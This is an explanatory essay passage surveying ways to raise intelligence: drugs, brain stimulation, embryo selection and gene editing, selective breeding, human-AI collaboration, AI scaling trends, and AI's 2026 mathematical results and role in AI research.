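Methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin) and amphetamines increase the activity of dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that carry signals between brain cells. Modafinil works partly in the same way. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues combined experiments on healthy adults and found that a dose of methylphenidate improved test performance by 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear effect. A gain of 0.21 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The improvements were mostly in memory, attention and self-control, and they last only as long as the drug does.

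The results are worse on more complicated tasks. Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people puzzles that involved filling a knapsack with the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. On any of the three drugs, people worked longer and moved more items around, but their choices became less systematic. Those who did better than average on a placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. This fits the earlier evidence that stimulants push the most able people past a balance they already have. In another experiment, chess players on modafinil or methylphenidate thought longer about their moves, and some ran out of time.

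### Electrodes and interfaces

The mildest kind of brain stimulation passes a current of one or two milliamps between pads on the scalp to make the neurons underneath slightly more or less likely to fire. Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) combined studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on any mental ability. One reason may be that most of the current never reaches the brain. Mihály Vöröslakos and colleagues found in human cadavers that the skin and skull diverted about three-quarters of it.

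Currents timed to match the brain's rhythms have done better. Robert Reinhart and John Nguyen (2019) used them on people in their sixties and seventies, whose working memory rose to about the level of people in their twenties for at least 50 minutes. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues used implanted electrodes in eight epilepsy patients with damaged memories. They recorded the signals each patient's brain produced while storing a memory correctly, then played similar signals back, which improved the patients' recall by about a third. Both experiments brought people's memory closer to normal, but neither raised it above normal.

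Brain-computer interfaces, another of Vinge's routes, read signals from the brain and turn them into commands or words. In 2023, surgeons implanted 256 electrodes in the brain of a man who had lost his speech to motor neurone disease. His doctors reported in 2024 that he could use them to produce about 32 words a minute from a large vocabulary, with 97.5 percent of the words correct. This greatly improved his ability to communicate, but ordinary speech runs at about 150 words a minute.

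A faster connection between brain and computer might not make a healthy person think better. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister calculated that people type, speak and play video games at only about 10 bits a second, even though their eyes take in many millions. If they are right, the slow step is the thinking between seeing and acting, and most of the capacity of a wire that carried a million bits a second would go unused. An interface could still help if it took over some of the thinking, but then most of the gain would come from the computer.

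### How polygenic scores work

To find the variants that affect intelligence, geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results. They then calculate a person's polygenic score by counting the person's copies of each variant (none, one or two), multiplying each count by the variant's estimated effect, and adding the products.

These scores predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings, for reasons that have little to do with biology. Well-educated parents pass on their genes and also fill the home with books, so a variant can look helpful because of the books. People also tend to marry others with similar education, and groups with different ancestry may live in different conditions. Comparing siblings removes most of these distortions, because siblings grow up in the same home and chance decides which of their parents'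 variants each one gets. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* calls this the "Mendelian lottery".

*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence*, a study by researchers at King's College London, compared 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins in this way. The score's correlation with general ability was 0.30 between unrelated adults but 0.15 within pairs of twins. For height, the figures were 0.61 and 0.53. The researchers don't consider the higher figure biased, since it is useful for predicting how well strangers will do. But parents choosing between embryos are choosing between siblings, so the lower figure applies to them.

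The study also found that the score predicted ability about equally well for people with very high and very low scores. This is some evidence that the effects of variants keep adding up, at least within the range found among living people.

### What choosing an embryo can achieve

In IVF, a clinic fertilises several eggs and grows them into embryos. The parents can have the embryos' DNA tested and use the one with the highest polygenic score. The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

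gain = expected best of n × spread among siblings × accuracy

The first term is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean. It is 0.56 standard deviations for 2 embryos, 1.16 for 5, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so each additional embryo adds less than the one before. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, took the spread to be 7.5 IQ points, so with perfect accuracy the best of ten embryos would gain 1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 points. They concluded that embryo selection alone might have a significant but probably not drastic impact over 50 years.

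The 7.5 points include only differences caused by genes. Siblings' actual IQs vary more, with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points if they correlate at 0.5. Published accuracies measure how well scores predict siblings' test results, so the calculation has to use 10.6 points as the spread and the correlation between scores and test results among siblings as the accuracy.

| Accuracy used | Share of sibling differences explained | Correlation | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
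|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of genetic effects | 50% | 0.71 | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| Claimed by the company Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | 0.44 | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Gusev's upper limit | 14% | 0.37 | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Gusev's figure for existing scores | 4.9% | 0.22 | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |
| King's College London twins, as adults | 2.3% | 0.15 | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |

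The third and fourth rows come from the geneticist Sasha Gusev, who estimated the most that selection could achieve with the best possible score of this kind. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, he put it at 6 points for ten embryos. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis by the writer Gwern Branwen using data from 2016 and 2017, gave a higher upper limit of 9 points.

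Some of the disagreement is about measurement. A test that takes a few minutes has a lot of random error, which makes any prediction of ability look less accurate than it is. If people's results from taking the test twice have a correlation of 0.6, then a correlation of 0.35 between the polygenic score and the test implies one of about 0.45 with the underlying ability. The King's College London score also used a 2018 study of intelligence, and newer scores can use more data. The true gain from choosing among ten embryos is therefore probably above 2.4 points, but it seems unlikely to exceed 7 at present.

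Many couples never get ten usable embryos. With two, the gain would be 2.6 points even at the accuracy Nucleus claims, and it would be smaller still if the chosen embryo failed to implant.

### Companies and their critics

Nucleus Genomics, an American company backed by Peter Thiel's investment firm, has let parents compare embryos since June 2025. It screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predicts height, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the company expects a difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who skipped the test would not be selecting the lowest-scoring embryo, so the benefit is better measured against an average one. The company puts that gain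 at 7.2 points, almost exactly what the formula gives.

On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which polices American advertising for the industry, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the division thought the company had overstated its accuracy for disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. Nucleus is appealing. The division also found that the evidence didn't show Nucleus could identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. That finding holds even on the company's own figures. With a correlation of 0.44, the higher-scoring of two embryos would turn out to have the higher IQ about 64 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for a correlation of 0.15 and 50 percent by chance.

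Professional bodies mostly oppose polygenic embryo screening. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said that clinics should not yet offer it, because there was too little evidence that it was safe and effective. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, writes that such organisations call the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. Doctors have a clearer reason to screen for diseases, but *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* found in September 2026 that even breast-cancer scores usually differed only modestly between embryos, and advised against using them alone in routine care. Scores also work best for people who resemble those in the original genetic studies, most of whom had European ancestry.

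Nobody has tested whether children selected this way have the predicted gain in IQ, and the oldest children selected with the Nucleus service are still babies. Even if the gain is real, it comes from choosing among children a couple could have had anyway, so it raises IQ only within the existing human range.

### Repeating the selection

Carl Shulman proposed in 2009 a way to repeat embryo selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. *Iterated embryo selection* describes how scientists would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. Each cycle would be a generation of breeding but might take months instead of 25 years.

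The number of rounds of selection needed for a large gain depends heavily on the accuracy of the genetic score. Raising the average to the level of the top-ranked living person would mean adding about 95 points. If each round chose the best of ten and the gains added up, a rough calculation gives 9 rounds with perfect knowledge of genetic effects, 14 with the accuracy Nucleus claims, and 39 with the accuracy from the London twins. The real numbers would be higher, because selection uses up genetic variation. The score also becomes less accurate over generations, because many of its variants have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited with others that do.

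The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells. Mice have been born from laboratory-grown eggs since 2012, but human cells have proved much harder. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks on their DNA that control which genes an embryo uses, and an embryo with the wrong marks may die or develop badly. *Methods for strong human germline engineering* treats getting these marks right as a central problem for every powerful genetic method.

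The same survey includes chromosome selection, which nobody can currently do in humans. Scientists would pick the better chromosome from each of a parent's 23 pairs. If all chromosomes mattered equally and scientists knew every genetic effect perfectly, choosing all 46 of a child's chromosomes this way would add about 40 points in one generation, compared with 11.5 for picking the best of ten embryos. The gain would be larger because scientists would make 46 separate choices, even though each would be between only two chromosomes.

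### Editing many genes at once

Scientists could also change an embryo's DNA directly. In *Heritable polygenic editing* (*Nature*, 2025), Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues calculated the possible effects of editing several variants at once. Changing ten variants would cut the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease from 5 percent to under 0.6 percent, and that of type 2 diabetes from 10 percent to 0.2 percent. Changing five would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations. They expect editing at tens or hundreds of places to become technically possible in about 30 years, and say it could produce people unlike any who have ever lived.

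The researchers did not model intelligence, though they mention it as a possible target. Raising it would take many more edits than changing cholesterol, which a few rare variants affect strongly. The typical variant they describe changes a trait by less than 1 percent of a standard deviation, which for IQ is 0.15 points. If an average embryo has one of the two copies of each helpful variant, adding the other gains at most 0.15 points. Raising IQ by 45 points would then take at least 300 edits, and by 95 points at least 633.

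Those figures assume that geneticists know which variants to change. Visscher and colleagues acknowledge that geneticists mostly don't, because a variant correlated with intelligence may only be near the one that affects it. This hardly matters for choosing embryos, since the two are usually inherited together, but editing the wrong variant does nothing useful. If half the edited variants were wrong, half the gain would disappear, and each wrong edit could still do harm.

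Another risk is that editing tools sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place, and the more cuts they make, the more mistakes they will make. A variant that helps with one thing may cause disease elsewhere in the body. Variants that are helpful alone might also interact harmfully, although Visscher and colleagues note that most genetic effects seem to add up. A group of scientists titled their reply in the same issue *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025).

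To reduce the danger, Visscher and colleagues suggest limiting editors to combinations of variants that already occur in living people. About one person in 2 billion, for example, has all ten protective variants against Alzheimer's. That rule would be sensible for disease, but it would rule out significant enhancement of intelligence, because nobody could exceed the best genomes that already exist.

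### What breeders have done

The best evidence that a trait can go far beyond its original range comes from farming. In 1896, researchers in Illinois began planting seeds from the maize with the most oil. The first ears they tested contained about 4 to 6 percent oil. After 100 generations, the average was over 20 percent. Chickens bred for meat have changed almost as much. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) gave the same feed to a breed from 1957 and one from 2005. After eight weeks, the 1957 breed weighed 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 breed weighed 4.2.

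Coin tosses show how this can happen without any new mutations. If 100 coins stand for 100 variants and heads are the helpful versions, most people have around 50 heads, only about one in a million has 74 or more, and nobody has 100. But every coin lands heads for somebody, so a breeder who keeps combining the best individuals can eventually get close to 100. The physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded a company that tests embryos, argued in 2014 that a person with nearly every helpful variant might have an IQ of 1,000. An IQ that high has no fixed meaning, but his reasoning is the same as for maize.

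Intelligence may be harder to breed for than oil content. From the 1920s Robert Tryon bred one line of rats for good performance in a maze and another for poor performance. After about seven generations the two lines' scores hardly overlapped, but further breeding made little difference. Lloyd Searle tested their descendants in 1949 and found that the "bright" rats were no better at many other tasks. They seemed to be hungrier and less distracted, which helps in a maze with food at the end.

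Selective breeding can have serious side effects. Modern meat chickens often have weak legs and failing hearts, and farmers have to restrict the feed of breeding birds to keep them healthy. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for large brains. Within two generations, the large-brained fish had brains about 9 percent bigger than a small-brained line, and the females learned a counting task better. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Humans with plenty of food might accept such drawbacks, as discussed under evolutionary trade-offs, but they would first have to know what the drawbacks were.

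Breeders test each generation by raising it, keeping the animals that do well and discarding the rest, so they can succeed without knowing which genes matter. Iterated embryo selection would lose this safeguard, because ten generations might pass in a dish before anyone grew up to be tested. If scientists did wait for each generation to grow up, 100 generations of people would take 2,500 years, and no decent society would discard the people who did badly. The breeding evidence makes it likely that human intelligence could go past its present range, but it gives much less reason to think that anyone could get there quickly and safely.

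The law is also an obstacle. Scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit heritable editing, according to *Briefly Noted* in Biopolitical Times, which comes from a group that opposes the practice. China imprisoned He Jiankui, who in 2018 announced the first births from edited embryos. A ban doesn't make enhancement impossible, and countries may come to fear that others will go ahead without them. In one survey that Visscher and colleagues cite, 64 percent of respondents in India favoured editing embryos for intelligence.

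### Are people who use AI enhanced?

A person with a good AI system can do things that no unaided person can. If intelligence is judged by performance, one could call the two together a single, more intelligent mind. Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark argued something similar in 1998 about a man with a failing memory who relied on a notebook. But the person has to contribute something for the pair to count as such a mind, so a better test is whether the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

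Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when the person was stronger than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was stronger. People working with AI also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

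In a 2024 experiment by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those who couldn't scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used their usual methods. Those using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from the models' suggestions.

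It is hard for a person to add much to the accuracy of a better AI. Suppose a doctor is right 70 percent of the time and an AI 90 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 63 percent of cases, only the AI in 27 percent and only the doctor in 7 percent. A doctor who always knew whom to believe would reach 97 percent. One who follows the AI in half of the cases where exactly one of them is right gets 80 percent, less than the AI alone. If the AI improves to 99 percent, even perfect judgement about whom to believe adds only 0.7 percentage points. The models in these experiments are now old, and people probably have less to add to newer ones.

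Another test is whether people do better once the AI is taken away. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had almost a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics, some of them with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 percent more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17 percent lower than that group on an exam where no one had AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm but didn't raise exam scores.

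People can learn lasting lessons from machines that are better than they are. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted unfamiliar chess ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters, who all got better at solving positions that used those ideas. In Go, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players since 1950. The quality of play had hardly changed for decades, but it rose after a program beat one of the world's best players in 2016, and players began to try more new moves. The best players are probably now better than any human was before 2016. But they have improved at only one game, and the programs they learned from still beat them easily.

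## What more computing and better algorithms have done for machines

Developers used more computing power and better algorithms to build Go programs that still beat the best human players, and they have improved most other kinds of AI in the same way. None of this required changing a brain, so machines provide the most direct evidence of how far ability can rise and what raising it requires.

### What ten times the computing buys

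A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is its average error on text it hasn't seen. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. A model with a loss of 0.69 typically gives the right token a probability of 50 percent.

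Loss falls in a regular way as developers put more computing into training:

L = E + A · C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computing, and E is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find the constants A and α by fitting the formula to measurements. The second term is the reducible error. If α is 0.05, using ten times as much computing multiplies it by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a reduction of about 11 percent.

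| Increase in computing | Reducible error that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% |
| 100 times | 79% |
| 1,000 times | 71% |
| 1 million times | 50% |
| 10 billion times | 32% |

Each further gain takes far more computing than the last, as people who expect diminishing returns would predict. But the formula has no limit except E, and nothing in it changes at the human level. The formula is only a summary of measurements, however, and Genewein and colleagues note that such laws have predicted progress well over limited ranges and have sometimes failed.

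Each whole-number step in OpenAI's version numbers once meant about 100 times more computing, according to a team member quoted in notes titled *GPT 4.5*. With an exponent of 0.05, that increase would cut the reducible error by 21 percent.

### Tenfold a year

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.5 by 3 gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. At that rate, effective compute would grow a millionfold about every six years, enough to halve a reducible error with an exponent of 0.05.

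They call the estimate conservative, because some studies find that algorithms improve sixfold a year. Growth in spending is the least likely of the three trends to last. If spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, developers would be spending about 9,500 times as much in ten years as they do now. If spending stopped growing, the other two trends would still give 4.5-fold growth a year, and halving the error would take about nine years.

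The figure for algorithms is less certain than it looks. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved the models as much as 12 times the computing would have, and better model designs as much as 3.7 times. Together, these gains equal about a 44-fold increase in computing over six years, or less than twofold a year. But the largest models in the study used only about a thirty-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-3, and it may have missed improvements that help only bigger models or that companies keep secret. The split between data and model design matters because developers have a limited supply of human-written text to collect and clean.

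### Practice and longer thought

Developers also improve models after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and the later training as giving it access to that knowledge.

A model can also use more computing when it answers, by writing out its reasoning or trying several approaches. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 10 percent chance of success, the attempts are independent, and the model can recognise a correct answer. It will solve the problem 65 percent of the time with ten attempts and 99 percent of the time with 44. If the chance per attempt is one in a million, all 44 attempts will almost certainly fail. Extra computing therefore helps most with problems that a model can already sometimes solve,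 and better training increases the number of such problems.

AI progress sped up when developers began to use both methods heavily, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. One of its measures, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning may not have focused on such conditions, so the gain may be narrower than the other measures imply.

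The gain from scaling up reinforcement learning may also be hard to repeat. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that developers at first used little computing for reinforcement learning, then quickly raised it to the scale of pretraining. Once the two are equal, computing for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total computing budget. The scale-up would then bring progress forward by less than a year in total.

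Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that higher spending on each answer probably doesn't explain most of the recent gains in what models can do. A commenter there proposed testing this by checking whether the cost of running models on long tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of its own codebase that the models had not seen in training. The losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, argues that most methods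 in AI only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict data.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the record of pretraining loss. From 2022 until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that it has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one draws the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a range of four to ten.

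This is surprising under the scaling law. With an exponent of 0.05 and no irreducible error, a fall from 0.80 to 0.64 in one year would take about 87 times as much effective compute, far more than the estimated tenfold increase. The exponent for OpenAI's code may well be larger, but the fall still needs an explanation.

gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The recent fast pace of progress may therefore come from OpenAI working through a backlog of ideas and unused computing power, in which case it should end when the backlog does.

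Part of the jump could also come from how it was measured. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI tested on a small amount of data and that newer models split text into tokens differently. Anthropic released its own curve on 4 December, and Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The two companies used different data, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

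### Small numbers and large gains

When loss falls from 0.91 to 0.76, the probability a model typically assigns to the right token rises only from 40 percent to 47 percent. These differences multiply with each token, so over 100 tokens of real code, the better model assigns the whole passage about 3.3 million times as much probability.

Tasks with many steps behave similarly. If a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time finishes 13 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it finishes 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 90 percent of the time. A model that improves from 50 to 60 percent per step gains many more percentage points but still almost never finishes even ten steps.

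Capability can also rise with little change in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on that later stage at all. A lower loss doesn't always bring more useful ability either, since a model can lower its loss by learning a company's habits of spacing and naming.

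Two kinds of measure disagree about 2026, perhaps because a model's test scores don't depend only on its loss. Techkoll reports that indexes combining many tests show no break to match the one in the losses of OpenAI's models. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, and that this skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half for recent models, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. Effective compute grows at about the same rate, so ability measured this way has been rising in proportion to compute, while the scaling law gives only 11 percent less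 error for a tenfold increase in compute.

Equal multiples of task length aren't equal gains in ability, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

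### How long the human range takes to cross

If something limits intelligence to about the human level, machines' progress should slow as they reach it. Katja Grace found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. In Go, a program won a prize in 1997 for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, according to Slate Star Codex. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

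Language models have crossed the range of human ability in mathematics much faster. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported a score of 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a contest for American school students in which a blank paper would have scored 37.5. About three and a half years later, AI was proving conjectures that leading mathematicians had failed to prove. Forecasting bots were clearly worse than professional forecasters, but matched them about a year later.

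These times don't all start from the same point, and a field that attracts attention later starts with better computers. Progress also depends on the method. A commenter at Slate Star Codex attributed the slow progress in chess to early programs searching every sequence of moves. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 35 times the computing. If computing power doubles every two years, that increase takes about ten years, although programs shortened the time by ignoring hopeless moves. AlphaGo had learned which moves were worth considering, so it needed to search far fewer.

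Slow progress through the range of human skill doesn't necessarily mean that a ceiling is near. Chess programs took decades to reach the world champion's level and then kept improving. They took that long because their method needed large increases in computing to produce small increases in skill.

### The ceiling on imitation

Training on human text is a more specific reason why language models might stop improving near the human level. A system trained to predict what people write gets no reward for writing something better. If it is trained only on the games of average chess players, the best prediction of their next move is often an average move.

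A model trained to predict what people will do can do better than the people it learned from. Suppose 101 people answer a question, and each has an independent 60 percent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, so a system that always gives the most common answer will be right more often than any of them. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. This method works by removing mistakes that differ from person to person. It doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake, and 1,500 is still far below a grandmaster's rating.

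Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. A scientist who spends a year on an experiment can report the result in one sentence. A model that reliably predicted that sentence from a description of the experiment would need more knowledge than the scientist had at the start. Training on text rewards such predictions, though the text may not contain enough information to make them possible.

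Developers get past the limit set by human examples more directly by training programs on a score instead. In self-play, the method behind AlphaZero, a program plays against itself, so its opponent is always about as good as it is, and the score is the result of each game. DeepMind tested the value of human examples in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without seeing any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

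Models can improve at mathematics and programming by trial and error, with rewards for answers that a computer can check. The computer can test whether a program runs correctly or whether each step of a proof follows, even if no person could have written the program or proof. The model still has to succeed occasionally, because it learns little when every attempt fails. Pretraining on human text makes it good enough for some attempts to succeed, and practice can then improve it further.

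### The mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of papers that one of its unreleased models had written. The company had given the model about 4,000 open problems, and the papers covered 372 of them, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model fully solved about 63 percent of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Forty-two percent came with complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

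Many of the 4,000 problems may have stayed open because few people had tried them. Solving problems that experts had worked on for decades is stronger evidence of superhuman ability, and AI solved several of these in the next seven weeks.

In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which says that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. People proved it in two dimensions in 2019, but not in general. According to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026), OpenAI's models found a proof for every dimension on 18 October and wrote it in Lean the next day. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. People had proved that conjecture only up to three dimensions, reaching the third in 2025.

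In the same announcement, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Lean confirmed the refutation. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (Yang 2026, in DoNews) reports that hundreds of papers had relied on the hypothesis. Most experts had believed it, so they were wrong about the answer as well as lacking a proof.

The determinant and the permanent of a square table of numbers are both sums of products of its entries. In the determinant, half of the products have a minus sign, which allows a shortcut. For a table with 20 rows, the determinant takes a few thousand multiplications, while the best known method for the permanent takes about 20 million steps. Since the late 1970s, mathematicians had tried to prove that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP.

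One approach was to ask how large a determinant must be to express the permanent of a table with n rows. In 2004 people proved that the determinant needs at least about n²/2 rows. OpenAI's October papers, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), raised this to a cubic bound. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which implies that no fixed power of n is enough. Both proofs have versions in Lean. Scott Aaronson described them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

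In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed what is now called the Riemann hypothesis, a rule that tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. Mathematicians failed to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

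This was joint work, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

If intelligence means performance, machines have passed the best human mathematicians at proving many clearly stated conjectures. They may have done so by making thousands of attempts quickly, without having better ideas than a person could have had. That would still be a gain, but only for tasks that reward many attempts.

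### Where the same machines do badly

Models have not improved as reliably at recognizing when they can't answer a question. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly on a test called AA-Omniscience. The figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4 percent in the firm's October tests. If two models with those rates each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, the first would give about 24 wrong answers and the second would give one or two.

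The gap between these models suggests that guessing is a weakness that training can reduce. A developer who rewards right answers and gives nothing for "I don't know" trains a model to guess, because even a 10 percent chance of a reward is better than none. Different rewards can train it to say that it doesn't know.

Scores also depend on the software around a model. In March 2026, the best models scored under 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the newest puzzle test in Chollet's series, while people could solve all of it. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Either score is an enormous improvement in eight months, but the 30-point difference means that a test measures the model and its setup together. Quoting only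 one score could make the same model look superhuman or well short of people.

Progress is harder to see, and probably slower, where no program can check the answer. For example, Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version of the proof of Riemann's hypothesis, and it ran to more than 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop." At two minutes a page, reading it would take about four years of full-time work. Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether an explanation is clear, so a developer who wants clear explanations has to rely on human judges or other models.

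The same difficulty affects business strategy, political judgement and much of science, where the right answer becomes known late or never. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the same methods will soon produce superhuman ability in those fields. It does show that machines trained first on human text need not stop at the human level in everything.

### AI in AI research

An intelligence explosion also requires that better machines help build their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

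That share doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only 35 percent faster. The gain would be larger if Claude also helped with work that people led, and smaller if people spent much of their time checking Claude's work.

METR's investigators found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises their report, which Cotra did not work on. The published version leaves out most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, including their reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

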